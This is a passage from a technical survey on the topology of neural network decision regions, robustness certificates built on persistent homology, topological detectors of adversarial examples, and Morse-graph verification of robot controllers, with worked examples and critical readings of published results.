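1. Average the two images to get a midpoint.
2. If the midpoint has a different label, move it by the smallest change that restores the right one.
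3. Sample the two straight segments that join the midpoint to the images. If every sample has the right label, stop.
4. Otherwise, repeat the procedure on each segment.

The samples are about 10,000 times closer together than the two images, but the researchers acknowledge that the decision boundary could still cross the path between two samples.

They also found a path for every pair in a third experiment, where one of the two images was random noise altered just enough to receive the label. Across all three experiments, the paths had about ten anchor points on average and were only 0.01% longer than a straight line. A path that much longer with a single bend in the middle would stray from the line by about 0.7% of its length. Three other networks gave similar results.

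The detours from a straight line are small, but they are necessary because decision regions are not convex. A random average of two images with the same label keeps that label about 80% of the time, but Fawzi and colleagues found that averages of five or more images usually do not. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) reports similar results for pictures of ships. Of the straight lines between pictures, 89% stayed in the ship region, and chains of lines that stayed in the region connected every pair.

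The regions may be connected even without training. In *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2024) also joined two synthetic inputs of one class in a network with random weights, using a path of four straight segments. They conjecture that this is an effect of high dimension. Suppose we divide the input space into small cubes and label each at random. In 3,072 dimensions, a cube has 6,144 neighbours, so even a label with a probability of 10% appears on about 614 of them, and cubes with that label easily link up. Real networks do not label neighbouring cubes independently, which is one reason this remains a conjecture.

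### Filling a loop with a surface

A region can be in one piece and still have a hole, like a ring. This can also happen in high-dimensional spaces. In ordinary space, a loop around an infinitely long wire cannot shrink to a point without crossing the wire, and the same happens in image space when the obstacle has two fewer dimensions than the space.

Swaminathan and Akgün test for such holes by trying to fill loops. They measure distance in grey levels, so that two images are 1 apart if every colour value differs by one step of its 8-bit scale. The resolution τ is 0.5. The procedure works as follows:

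1. Join four images with the same label into a loop, using the path algorithm of Fawzi and colleagues. The loop stays fixed from then on.
2. Stretch a patch across the four images, so that each point of the patch is a weighted average of them.
3. Check the labels on a grid of points in the patch. If all are right, accept the patch.
4. Otherwise, cut the patch into four. If a new corner inside the loop has the wrong label, repair it by moving it in small steps until the label is right.
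5. Treat the smaller patches the same way, but accept any patch that is at most τ across if its four corners have the right label, without checking its interior.
6. Stop after 14 levels of cutting. If the procedure has not accepted every patch by then, the loop is unresolved.

Swaminathan and Akgün ran this procedure on six ImageNet classifiers, with one loop for each of the 1,000 labels in each classifier. It filled all 6,000 loops and never needed more than ten levels of cutting.

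| Model | Loops filled | Filled without cutting | Mean number of patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1,000 of 1,000 | 15.9% | 15,644 |
| DenseNet-121 | 1,000 of 1,000 | 6.5% | 24,248 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 1,000 of 1,000 | 8.4% | 21,188 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 1,000 of 1,000 | 38.6% | 5,197 |
| ViT-B/16 | 1,000 of 1,000 | 27.9% | 6,799 |
| Swin-T | 1,000 of 1,000 | 41.5% | 4,462 |

The number of patches is an unreliable measure of how complicated a region is. For two of the models, Swaminathan and Akgün connected the same four images in a different order, and in about one class in five this changed whether the loop needed any cutting.

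They also compared trained and untrained networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. The procedure filled all 2,000 loops in two trained networks, but only 877 of 1,520 in two networks with random weights. The other 643 loops do not necessarily surround holes, since a different surface might fill them. Because an untrained network gives nearly every image the same label, the researchers first subtracted each label's average score. This changes the decision regions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training.

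A denser check of two filled loops in Swin-T found six wrong labels among 8,450 points. All six were on the same surface, in patches that the procedure had accepted because of their size. So that surface leaves the region in places, although a small correction might fix it. Its mesh has 14,161 patches, more than three times the 4,225 points checked on it, so the check may have missed other errors.

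The perfect record also holds only at the default resolution. At three other settings, from 1.0 down to 0.125, the repair step failed on 13 of 588 attempts. These failures do not show that there are holes either.

### A region with a known hole

Swaminathan and Akgün built an artificial region with a hole to check that the test can fail. Two of the region's 3,072 coordinates must lie in a flat ring, and the other 3,070 can take any value. One test loop winds around the hole, so no surface in the region can fill that loop. The other loop stays on one side of the ring and is easy to fill.

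With a hole of radius 12, the procedure filled the second loop with a single patch. On the winding loop it produced 73,249 patches, of which 14,732 reached the cutting limit without meeting either acceptance rule. The program's success flag was still "true" for both loops, so a user who relied on it would have missed the hole. The researchers count a loop as filled only if no patch reaches the limit unaccepted.

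They then made the hole smaller, keeping the resolution at 0.5:

| Hole radius | Radius divided by τ | Winding loop | Patches left at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 24 | unresolved | 14,732 |
| 4 | 8 | unresolved | 1,456 |
| 1 | 2 | unresolved | 96 |
| 0.5 | 1 | unresolved | 24 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | wrongly accepted | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | wrongly accepted | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | wrongly accepted | 0 |

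The procedure correctly left the loop unresolved whenever the hole's radius r was at least τ, and wrongly accepted it whenever r was τ/2 or less. The rule for small patches explains this. Any surface that fills the winding loop must cover the centre of the hole. A patch that covers the centre has two corners at least 120 degrees apart as seen from there. Both corners are outside the hole, so they are at least √3 · r apart. A patch at most τ across can therefore cover the centre only if r is at most τ/√3, or about 0.29 here. The experiment included no radius between 0.25 and 0.5.

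### What a filled loop is worth as assurance

The strength of a result like "all 6,000 loops filled" depends on how large a hole the test could miss and whether the same program failed on a region with a known hole. A resolution of half a grey level is an average over the whole image. An ImageNet input has 150,528 colour values, so changing one of them by 194 grey levels is roughly as large a change as changing all of them by half a grey level. The result on the known hole also applies only to the ring and loop used in that check. In a real classifier, the test can detect a hole only if one of the chosen loops winds around it, and Swaminathan and Akgün tried one loop per label in each ImageNet model.

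Even a perfect loop test would miss an enclosed pocket of inputs with a dangerous label, which is the kind of hole that matters most for safety. A region can surround such a pocket and still be simply connected, like the tennis ball in the first section. To find the pocket, a test would have to try to fill closed surfaces of much higher dimension than a loop, and neither test does this.

Both tests also avoid the inputs that a safety verifier looks for. On the trained CIFAR-100 networks, the median loop needed more than 5,000 repairs, each starting from a misclassified mixture of images. If the safety property requires all these mixtures to keep their label, each of these points is a counterexample, but the loop test can still succeed after repairing them.

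### What a network's width guarantees

For some narrow networks, a theorem guarantees that regions are connected, so there is no need to sample. Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein (2018), in *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions*, proved that every decision region is in one piece if

- no hidden layer has more neurons than the layer before it;
- the weight matrices of all hidden layers have full rank;
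- the activation function is continuous, strictly increasing and takes every real value, like leaky ReLU.

These are almost the same conditions that make a network an open map, except that sigmoid and tanh do not qualify because their values are bounded. (With a single hidden layer, they do.)

The proof works backwards from the output. Linear inequalities on the last hidden layer's values define the region for a label, so it is convex there. Undoing an activation reshapes the set without tearing it. Undoing a full-rank matrix with fewer rows than columns only extends the set along the directions that the matrix maps to zero. The set therefore stays in one piece back to the input. The same argument also proves a stronger result than the theorem, that the region is homeomorphic to the whole input space and so has no holes or enclosed pockets. *Topological properties of basins of attraction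 and expressiveness* (2020) proves connectedness another way.

The theorem fails for ordinary ReLU. Nguyen and colleagues construct a ReLU network with two neurons in every layer and a class region in two pieces. The theorem also fails if a hidden layer may have one more neuron than the network has inputs, as they show with a trained network that has two inputs and a hidden layer of three leaky ReLUs.

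*On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks* (Beise, Dias Da Cruz and Schröder, 2018) proves a weaker result that does cover ReLU, as well as any continuous, strictly monotonic activation. If no layer is wider than the input, every piece of every decision region extends to infinity, so the network cannot surround a bounded piece of one label with other labels. *On transversality of bent hyperplane arrangements and the topological expressiveness* (Grigsby and Lindsey, 2020) studies ReLU networks with two labels and one hidden layer that has one more neuron than there are inputs. Except in special cases, each region in these networks can have at most one bounded piece. The hexagon in the section on exact maps came from a network of this size, with two inputs and three hidden neurons, so its region already had the maximum of one bounded piece.

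These theorems concern all real-valued inputs, but pixel values have limits. A region that is connected over all real inputs can split into several pieces when inputs are restricted to those limits. Beise and colleagues give an example on a square, using a ReLU network with two inputs. A path connecting two images may therefore have to pass through inputs that are not valid images. Swaminathan and Akgün also allow their surfaces to leave the range of valid pixel values.

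Practical image classifiers are usually too wide for any of these results to apply. The CIFAR-100 networks in the loop test have 3,072 inputs and 65,536 neurons in their first layer.

### Why connected regions still have adversarial examples

A region can have the simplest possible shape, like the half-plane in the first section, and still contain inputs close to its boundary. When a linear classifier has many inputs, most images can be close to the boundary. Suppose there are two labels and 3,072 inputs, every weight is 1 or −1, and the pixel values vary independently around their averages with a standard deviation of 50 grey levels. The score then typically differs from its average by about 50 · √3,072, or 2,771. Changing every pixel by one grey level, each in the direction that moves the score toward the boundary, shifts the score by 3,072. If the decision boundary is at the average score,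 this change alters the label of about 73% of images.

Enormous changes in 3,071 other independent directions leave the same classifier's score unchanged. Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, found similar behaviour in deep networks. Their algorithm starts from one image and moves towards another, removing the part of each step that would change the network's confidence. In one example, it turned a picture of a goose into an image that looks like a terrier, while ResNet-50's confidence in the goose class stayed high. Over about 1,000 starting images with five targets each, the final images differed from their targets by an average of about two grey levels per pixel. Along the straight lines from the final images back to the starting images, confidence in the original class averaged 96%.

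The goose region is therefore connected to inputs that are nearly identical to pictures of other things. A path test that joins a real goose image to one of these inputs succeeds, even though classifying the second image as a goose is a serious error. Training the network to resist small perturbations did not remove the problem. In a ResNet-50 trained this way, the final images differed more from their targets, but average confidence along the lines was still 93%.

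In narrow networks, connectedness can force a class region to go around or through the wrong class. Nguyen and colleagues trained a network to separate images of the digit 1 rotated by 15 to 20 degrees in either direction from those rotated by at most 5 degrees. The network met the conditions of their theorem, so the region for the first class had to be in one piece, although its two groups of training images lay on opposite sides of the second class. The researchers found a path connecting the two groups through a slightly altered image of the second class, which the network confidently mislabeled. They recommend wider networks, which can keep such groups apart. But width alone is not a remedy, since the first layer of ResNet-50 is about five times as wide as its input.

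## Robustness certificates and attack detectors built on persistent homology

Persistent homology gives only estimates when it is used to describe a network's decision regions from samples. It can contribute to a proof of robustness when it is used to convert each input into a persistence diagram, which is then passed to a classifier. The inputs are usually point clouds or graphs, such as molecules. The proof relies on a theorem that small changes to the input cause only small changes in the diagram.

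### The stability theorem

The theorem requires a distance between diagrams, usually the bottleneck distance d_B. *Statistical Inference for Persistence Diagrams via Landmark Embeddings* (Bagchi, Majhi and colleagues, 2026) defines it through matchings, which pair points of one diagram with points of the other and can leave points unpaired. Each pair is assigned the difference in the radius of appearance or the difference in the radius of disappearance, whichever is larger. Each unpaired point is assigned half its lifetime, because that is how far both its coordinates have to move before they are equal and the feature vanishes. Every matching has a largest assigned value, and d_B is the smallest of these maxima over all matchings.

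Let D be the diagram of a point cloud, and D′ its diagram after some or all of the points have moved. If no point moves by more than δ, then

d_B(D, D′) ≤ δ.

This is because a ball of radius r around a point's old position lies inside the ball of radius r + δ around its new one. The old union of balls at radius r therefore lies inside the new union at r + δ, which lies inside the old union at r + 2δ. A loop that exists in the old union from r to r + 2δ must also exist in the new one at r + δ. Turning this into a matching of all the points in the two diagrams takes more work. By a similar theorem for functions, first proved in 2005, a function's diagram moves by at most δ if none of its values changes by more than δ.

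The six points on a circle of radius 1 from the section on persistent homology have one loop, at (0.5, 1) in the diagram. If every point moves 0.1 towards the centre, the circle's radius becomes 0.9 and the loop moves to (0.45, 0.9). The larger of the changes in the two coordinates is 0.1, which equals the theorem's upper bound.

### From a margin to a certificate

Suppose a classifier computes one score per label from the diagram, and no score changes by more than Kε when the diagram moves by ε. K is then a Lipschitz constant of the classifier. Let M be the margin between the best score and the second best. If the diagram moves by ε, the best score falls by at most Kε and any other score rises by at most Kε, so the label stays the same as long as

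ε < M / (2K).

By the stability theorem, the label also stays the same if every point of the cloud moves by less than M/(2K).

For example, a simple classifier could give the label "ring" a score of h, half the lifetime of the longest-lived loop, and "no ring" a score of 0.2 − h. Since h is the bottleneck distance from the diagram to an empty one, it changes by at most ε when the diagram moves by ε, so K = 1. For the six points, h is 0.25, so the scores are 0.25 and −0.05, the margin is 0.3, and the certified radius is 0.15. No larger radius would be correct for diagrams, because moving the loop from (0.5, 1) to (0.65, 0.85) makes the two scores equal.

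This proves a safety property in the sense of the earlier sections. The input set contains every arrangement in which each of the six points has moved by less than 0.15. This set has 12 dimensions, but the proof needs only one run of the classifier.

The guarantee about moving points does not cover adding one. A seventh point at the centre of the circle replaces the loop with six small ones, which appear at 0.5 and disappear at 0.58. This reduces h to 0.04 and changes the label to "no ring". The certificate is still correct, because the diagram has moved by more than 0.15.

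### Stable rank networks

Agerberg, Guidolin and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Robustness via Topological Representations*, built a trainable classifier whose first step turns a persistence diagram into a vector called a stable rank. In the version they report results for, this vector lists half the lifetime of each loop, longest first. If the diagram moves by ε, no entry changes by more than ε. The list omits the radii at which loops appear, so two diagrams with the same lifetimes get the same label.

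The vector then passes through five layers of an unusual type of neuron, which outputs

max |xᵢ − wᵢ| + b,

where the maximum is over all inputs xᵢ, and the weights wᵢ and the offset b are learned. If no input changes by more than ε, neither does the output. The whole network therefore has K = 1, and a single run gives the certified radius M/2. (The paper prints the condition the wrong way round, as if the label were safe for changes of at least M/(2K).)

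The researchers tested the network on ORBIT5K, a standard set of 5,000 point clouds in the unit square. Each cloud has 1,000 points and comes from repeating the rule

x ← x + r·y(1 − y), then y ← y + r·x(1 − x),

keeping only the fractional parts. The classifier has to tell which of five values of r produced the cloud, using only the diagram of loops. For comparison, they attacked PersLay, an existing neural network for diagrams with no limit on its Lipschitz constant. Their attack searches for a nearby diagram that gets the wrong label, and it can add new points close to the diagonal.

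| Allowed change in the diagram (× 1,000) | Stable rank network, proved correct | PersLay, correct after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.6% | 84.4% |
| 0.00001 | 79.6% | 27.4% |
| 0.01 | 78.8% | 27.4% |
| 0.1 | 74.6% | 24.8% |
| 1 | 51.3% | 24.8% |

Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The true gap may be larger than the table shows, since the left-hand figures are lower limits and a better attack could reduce those on the right. On the same scale, two diagrams from the same class are on average 0.9 to 5 apart, depending on the class, so a change of 1 is substantial. PersLay's collapse at tiny distances probably has to do with how the bottleneck distance treats short-lived loops. It counts only the largest change, so adding many such loops increases the distance no more than adding one.

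If the diagram's coordinates are ball radii, as the paper describes them, a change of 1 in the table corresponds to moving every point by up to 0.001, a thousandth of the square's side. Some common software records squared radii instead, which would change the conversion.

### A certificate about the training data

A certificate can also concern the training data rather than changes to the input. *A Closed-Form Persistence-Landmark Pipeline for Certified Point-Cloud and Graph Classification* (Majhi, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) describes PLACE, a method that lays a grid of landmarks over the persistence diagram. For each landmark, PLACE adds up how close the diagram's points are to it, and the totals form a vector. The classifier averages the training vectors of each class and gives a new input the label of the nearest average.

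With more training data, these averages would shift. PLACE computes a radius r that should contain the shift with 95% probability, and compares it with half the distance between the two closest averages. If r is smaller, the classifier agrees with the one that unlimited data would produce, except on inputs near the border between two classes. This does not prove that the label is correct or that it would stay the same if the input changed.

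On the molecular dataset DHFR, the condition held in 99% of training runs, but the classifier was right only about 59.5% of the time. Always choosing the larger class would be right 61% of the time.

On MUTAG, a set of 188 molecules, the condition held in every run and accuracy was 85.0%, compared with 88.4% for an uncertified linear classifier on the same vectors. However, the formula for r omits a term that is negligible only when r is very small. With the values in the paper's worked calculation for MUTAG, r is 0.43 without the term and 0.83 with it, which is above the limit of 0.785. The results table implies a smaller value for one of the inputs, which would bring r back below the limit, so it is unclear whether the certificate applies.

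The condition held in nearly all runs on six of the 12 datasets, in a few runs on two, and in no runs on the other four. On ORBIT5K, one of those four, the nearest-average classifier was right 33.9% of the time and the linear classifier 87.2%.

### COMPLEX and the gap between certified and accurate

A later system from the same group does much better on ORBIT5K. In *COMPLEX*, Majhi, Mitra and colleagues (2026) vary both the radius of the balls and a measure of how sparse the points are nearby at once. Ordinary persistent homology allows only one quantity to vary, so the method computes a diagram along each of eight straight lines through the plane of the two quantities. With 200 landmarks per line, each cloud becomes a vector of 1,600 numbers. To compare two clouds, the researchers take the bottleneck distance on each line, multiply it by a weight for the line's direction, and use the largest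 result.

Earlier methods of this kind guaranteed only that similar clouds get similar vectors. COMPLEX also guarantees, under a condition that the user can check, that clouds at least τ apart get vectors at least

τ / (4√200)

apart. At τ = 1.22, the median distance between clouds of different classes, this is 0.0216. The closest such pair in a sample had vectors 0.095 apart, so the guarantee was within a factor of about four of the real value. The condition held for all 1,000 pairs that the researchers checked.

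They then attached guarantees to three classifiers that use these vectors:

| Classifier | Accuracy | Guarantee | How far it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest average | 73.4% | Same label as with unlimited training data | 1.5% of test clouds |
| Nearest neighbour | 67–78% | Label survives a change in the diagrams | At most 1.5% of test clouds |
| Support vector machine | 91.2% | Label survives a change in the diagrams | Median radius 0.0000013 |

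COMPLEX mainly compares the first classifier, which the paper calls certified, with the third, which it calls uncertified. The 73.4% figure is the ordinary accuracy of the nearest-average rule, not the share of clouds with a proof. The strict test certified only 1.5% of predictions, and 92.2% of those were correct. A sharper version certified 26.9% in another configuration, and 85.9% of those were correct. Both versions certify agreement with the unlimited-data classifier, as in PLACE.

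The nearest-neighbour guarantee does concern changes to the input. It applies when the distance from a test cloud's vector to a training vector is less than half the guaranteed separation between classes. This almost never happens, because the classes are interleaved. For a typical test cloud, the nearest example of the second-closest class is only 10% further away than the nearest example of the closest class. Even replacing the guaranteed separation with the true one left coverage below 1.5%.

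The support vector machine is much more accurate because it combines information from the whole training set, but this makes its scores very sensitive. A change of ε in the diagrams can move the vector by up to √8 · 50 · ε, or about 141ε, since there are eight lines and the system keeps 50 points per diagram. The classifier can then amplify this movement by a factor of 300 to 15,000. With a margin of 1 and a factor of 5,000, the certified radius is 1/(141 × 5,000), or about 0.0000014, which is roughly a millionth of the typical distance between classes. Majhi and colleagues conclude that a useful guarantee for this classifier, if one exists, will not come from a Lipschitz constant.

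These numbers mean only that the method cannot rule out the classifier failing under such tiny changes, not that it does fail. Stable rank networks obtain useful radii on the same dataset because training keeps their Lipschitz constant at or below 1, but this lowers accuracy by about 12 percentage points compared with COMPLEX.

### Which changes the guarantees cover

A stable rank network's certificate covers every diagram within the certified radius. By the stability theorem, it also covers every point cloud whose points have each moved by less than a corresponding distance. COMPLEX's guarantees apply only to its shortened diagrams, not to the original cloud. The system keeps the 50 longest-lived points of each diagram, and a tiny change can swap the 50th and 51st, which may lie far apart. A stable rank avoids this problem because each entry in a sorted list of lifetimes is stable, so a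 shortened list is stable too.

Replacing points with random ones can change a diagram much more than moving all of them slightly. When the researchers replaced each point with a random one with 5% probability, COMPLEX's accuracy on ORBIT5K fell from 90.9% to 83.8%. At 30%, it fell to 61.9%. The accuracy of a comparable method that varied only the radius fell from 87.2% to 49.4%, so the second quantity helps. The experiment tested only random replacements, so it doesn't guarantee robustness against deliberately chosen points.

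The stability theorem alone cannot certify an ordinary image network, because such a network takes pixels as input instead of a persistence diagram. The theorem limits how far a small change to an image can move its diagram, but the same change may still alter the network's scores a great deal. Bounding the change in scores requires analysing the network itself, for example by propagating bounds through its layers.

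An image classifier can take diagrams as input. If we treat brightness as a function on the grid of pixels, changing every pixel by at most ε moves the diagram by at most ε, so M/(2K) is a certified radius for pixel changes. But the diagram discards information that the task may need. Turning an image of a 6 upside down makes it look like a 9 but leaves its diagram unchanged, so a classifier that reads only diagrams cannot tell the two images apart.

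### Detecting attacks from a network's activations

Another approach leaves the image network as it is and uses topology to flag suspicious inputs. Gebhart and Schrater (2017), in *Adversary Detection in Neural Networks via Persistent Homology*, compute a diagram from what happens inside the network when it processes an image:

1. Treat every neuron as a point and every connection as an edge.
2. Give each edge the size of the signal it carries, ignoring the sign. An activation of 0.5 and a weight of −3 give an edge of strength 1.5.
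3. Add the edges from strongest to weakest, and record when separate groups of neurons appear and merge.
4. Compare the resulting diagram with those of other images, using a distance that adds up the differences between matched points instead of taking only the largest.

In one example, an image of a 1 altered so that the network read it as a 7 still had a diagram much like that of the original 1. An image of a 7 altered to be read as a 1 had a diagram less similar to the original 1's, although the network gave both images the same label. The diagram thus seemed to depend more on the image than on the label, so a detector can look for a mismatch between the diagram and the label.

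On handwritten digits, the detector reached 98% accuracy and an F₁ score of 0.98, a measure that penalizes both missed attacks and false alarms. The altered images came from Carlini and Wagner's attack, which searches for the smallest change, measured by Euclidean distance, that produces a chosen wrong label.

A detector that is highly accurate in a test like this can still raise many false alarms in use. If it catches 98% of attacks and wrongly flags 2% of normal images, and one image in 1,000 is an attack, then about 95% of the images it flags are normal.

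A more serious objection is that an attacker who knows about the detector can try to avoid it. Gebhart and Schrater acknowledge, citing a review by Carlini and colleagues, that detection methods are not very robust, especially against such attackers. They also note that changing the objective of the attack they used can make it fool additional detectors. The 98% figure is for the attack in its published form, so it does not show how well their detector would work against an attacker who tries to avoid it.

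In this case the attacker would look for an image that gets the wrong label but has a normal-looking diagram. The attack on PersLay suggests that this is feasible, since Agerberg and colleagues used gradients to change the label while keeping the distance between diagrams small. However, they could change the diagram directly, while someone attacking the digit detector can change only the pixels and has to control both the label and the activations, which may be harder.

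A proof would have to show that every image in a given input set either gets the right label or triggers the detector. Such a proof is possible in principle for a ReLU network, because the strengths at which groups of neurons appear and merge are piecewise linear functions of the pixels. But a verifier would have to analyse the network and the detector together, which is harder than checking the network alone.

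## Controllers that run in a loop

A classifier handles each input separately, but a controller's output changes its next input. A robot's network reads the current state, such as the angle and speed of each joint, and returns a command. The command moves the robot to a new state, which the network reads next. If x is the state, u is the network and f describes the physics over one time step, then

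next state = f(x, u(x)).

A controller can satisfy a property of single steps in every state and still fail when it runs in a loop. Suppose a car has to stay within 1 metre of the centre of its lane, and a verifier proves that the controller never moves it sideways by more than 0.1 metres per step. A controller that moves the car 0.05 metres to the right at every step satisfies this property, but the car, starting from the centre, leaves the permitted range at step 21. The requirement therefore has to apply to whole sequences of states. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) defines a system's behaviour in terms of such sequences.

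The obvious approach is to compute the reachable set for one step, use it as the input set for the next, and repeat. The wrapping effect then builds up over time steps as well as layers. Suppose each step rotates the state by 45 degrees, as in the earlier example, but also shrinks it by a factor of 0.8. After ten steps, a square of starting states has shrunk to 11% of its original width, while the enclosing box computed step by step has grown to 3.4 times that width. Even with better enclosures, the proof covers only the steps that were computed.

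### Morse graphs

A Morse graph describes where a system can end up over unlimited time, using only one-step bounds. Vieira, Granados and colleagues (2022), in *Morse Graphs*, applied this tool to robot controllers. Their method has four steps:

1. Divide the state space into cells, and simulate the system for a fixed time from every corner.
2. For each cell, list all the cells it might reach. Let d be the cell's diagonal and L a Lipschitz constant of the simulated step. Every state in the cell is within d/2 of a corner, so it ends up within Ld/2 of that corner's end point. The list contains every cell that touches a ball of this radius around one of the end points.
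3. Draw an arrow from each cell to every cell on its list. Merge any cells that can all reach one another into a single node. The nodes that contain at least one arrow form the Morse graph, since the system can stay or return only there.
4. A node of the Morse graph from which no path leads to another node contains an attractor, a set of states where the system can settle. If every path from a cell ends in the same such node, the cell belongs to that attractor's region of attraction.

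For example, suppose a cart runs on a track from −6 to 6 metres, and its controller moves it from position x to 3x, but never beyond 3.2 metres on either side. The cart settles at 3.2 if it starts to the right of 0, and at −3.2 if it starts to the left. With cells 1 metre wide, d = 1 and L = 3, so the radius is 1.5. The right half of the track gives these arrows, and the left half is its mirror image:

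| Cell | Its ends move to | Bound on the next position | Cells it might reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 and 3 | −1.5 to 4.5 | the seven from −2 to 5 |
| 1 to 2 | 3 and 3.2 | 1.5 to 4.7 | the four from 1 to 5 |
| 2 to 3, 3 to 4, 4 to 5 | 3.2 | 1.7 to 4.7 | the four from 1 to 5 |
| 5 to 6 | 3.2 | 1.7 to 4.7 | the four from 1 to 5 |

The four cells from 1 to 5 can all reach one another, so they merge into one node, and no arrow leaves it. The cell from 5 to 6 leads only to this node. The two cells on either side of 0 form another node, with paths to both the right-hand and left-hand attractors. The right-hand region of attraction therefore includes the interval from 1 to 6, and starting points between −1 and 1 are "undecided". With cells 0.1 metres wide, the undecided strip shrinks to between −0.2 and 0.2, and the right-hand attractor must lie between 3.0 and 3.4.

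The conclusion holds for all time because one step sends the whole interval from 1 to 6 into its own interior. Such a set is called an attracting block, and the system can never leave it. Loose bounds add arrows, which can enlarge the undecided area but cannot produce a false claim.

Topology can also show that a node is not an artefact of loose bounds. In the attracting block from −6 to 6, shrinking everything outside the middle node to a single point joins the two ends of the middle piece into a loop. The cart's motion carries this loop once around itself. The Conley index records this using homology, the theory behind Betti numbers. Here the index is non-trivial, which proves that the cart can stay in the middle node forever, as it does at position 0. A trivial index would be inconclusive.

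### When the graph is a proof

The proof depends on the bounds in step 2. If L is a true upper limit, the regions of attraction are proved, but Vieira and colleagues acknowledge that in practice only an estimate of L is available.

Estimating L from the corners can miss a fault between them. Suppose a defect in the controller sends the cart from position 5.5 to −3.2, while from 5.4 and 5.6 it still goes to 3.2. The corners behave as before, so comparing neighbouring corners still gives an estimate of L = 3, and the graph wrongly assigns the whole cell from 5 to 6 to the right-hand attractor. The true L is 64, which makes the radius 32 metres and the graph useless. If the physics is known, it is better to propagate each cell through the network and the physics with a sound method such as interval arithmetic, because then only the cell with the defect gets a wide bound.

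When the physics is known only from data, the bound has to include the error of the learned model. *Rigorously Characterizing Dynamics with Machine Learning* (2025) proves that a network sufficiently close to the true map at every state can give rigorous results about the real system. It is difficult to prove that a network is this close everywhere, including at states absent from the data.

*Data-Efficient Characterization of the Global Dynamics of Robot Controllers with Confidence Guarantees* (2022) uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. The method handles systems with two to four state variables. Because the confidence level applies to each point separately, a graph with 65,536 cells could have more than 3,000 wrong bounds at 95% confidence, so the result is an estimate.

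In *Topological Dynamics via Learned Hybrid Systems*, Rivas, Kalies and colleagues (2025) instead fit a model that switches between simple equations. On a genetic switch with two stable states, their model used data from 50 runs and produced the correct Morse graph, with three nodes, while the Gaussian process produced 19 nodes because it assumes smoothness. They also state that widening every bound by the model's maximum error makes the graph valid for the real system. Their proof assumes that a box around the points where a cell's corners end up also contains the points where the rest of the cell ends up. This is not always true. For example, on the cell from −1 to 1, the map 1 − x² sends both corners to 0 but sends the midpoint to 1. The result therefore needs a separate proof that the box is large enough.

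### The 2022 robot experiments

Vieira and colleagues tested a pendulum, a car that cannot reverse, and an acrobot, which is a two-link arm with a motor only at the middle joint. Some controllers were classical, such as the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), and others were neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. For comparison, they trained a second network to act as a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that decreases until the system settles. The table shows how much of the true region of attraction, as estimated by dense simulation, each method found and how many millions of simulation steps it used.

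| System and controller | State variables | Lyapunov network | Morse graph | Steps, Lyapunov | Steps, Morse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, LQR | 2 | 97.5% | 97.5% | 667 | 6.6 |
| Pendulum, learned | 2 | 30.2% | 98.5% | 342 | 6.6 |
| Car, LQR | 3 | 7.6% | 0% | 9.9 | 520 |
| Car, classical nonlinear | 3 | 10.2% | 86.7% | 37.5 | 13 |
| Car, learned | 3 | 91.5% | 100% | 705 | 520 |
| Acrobot, LQR | 4 | 89.1% | 96.4% | 5,700 | 1,100 |
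| Acrobot, learned then LQR | 4 | 13.8% | 98.8% | 533 | 2,100 |

The paper describes the Morse graph as requiring one or two orders of magnitude less computation, but this is true only of the pendulum. On the other systems, it required between a fifth and 53 times as much computation.

For the car with the LQR controller, the cells were too large. With about a million cells, 74% of the state space merged into a single node, and the method could not assign any state to the goal's region of attraction. This result was inconclusive, but the competing methods gave false results, because some paths that start near the goal leave the permitted area. Vieira and colleagues report no false results from the Morse graphs, although their bounds relied on estimated Lipschitz constants.

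The number of cells limits the method to systems with a few state variables. The acrobot has four, so a million cells divide the range of each variable into about 32 intervals. At the same resolution, a system with six variables needs about a billion cells. *Data-driven Identification of Attractors Using Machine Learning* (2025) reduces the number by learning cells that fit the system instead of using a regular grid.

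### MORALS and learned low-dimensional spaces

A walking robot has dozens of state variables, but its controller often confines the motion to a much simpler set of states. *MORALS* (Vieira, Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues, 2023) uses recorded runs to train three networks together. An encoder compresses each state to two numbers, a second network predicts how these numbers change, and a decoder reconstructs the state. The method then builds the Morse graph on the two-dimensional space. To predict whether the robot will succeed from a new state, it encodes the state and looks up its cell.

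| System | State variables | Training runs | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 4 | 1,024 | 94% | 85% |
| Pole on a cart | 5 | 1,440 | 86% | 77% |
| Humanoid getting up | 67 | 1,000 | 91% | 91% |
| Three-fingered hand (real robot) | 96 | 3,072 | 90% | 97% |

Precision is the share of accepted starts that succeed, and recall is the share of successful starts that the method accepts. The pendulum and cart results are informative because only 15 to 35% of starts succeed. The humanoid result is much weaker than it looks. With a three-dimensional space, the method accepted every start and had 89% precision, so about 89% of starts must succeed. At that rate, the humanoid result means that out of 100 starts, MORALS would accept 81 of the 89 that succeed and 8 of the 11 that fail.

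Wider bounds did not solve this. Multiplying L by four raised precision on the humanoid only from 91% to 92%, while recall fell to 48%. The researchers also restarted every trial that found fewer than two attractors. Doing so requires knowing in advance that the system can both succeed and fail.

*V-MORALS* (Aladin, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) replaced the state variables with short sequences of camera images. On the humanoid with a three-dimensional space, every accepted start succeeded, and recall was 73%. That recall matches accepting 66 of 91 successful starts, and with 66 acceptances, all correct, the true error rate among accepted starts could still be about 4%. Adding noise to the images lowered the F-score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.84 to 0.30.

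### What the learned space does to the guarantee

A Morse graph on the compressed space can be a proof about the network that predicts the compressed states, but it proves nothing about the robot without a link between that network and the robot. For example, an encoder could drop a joint's speed and give the same code to a standing robot and a falling one.

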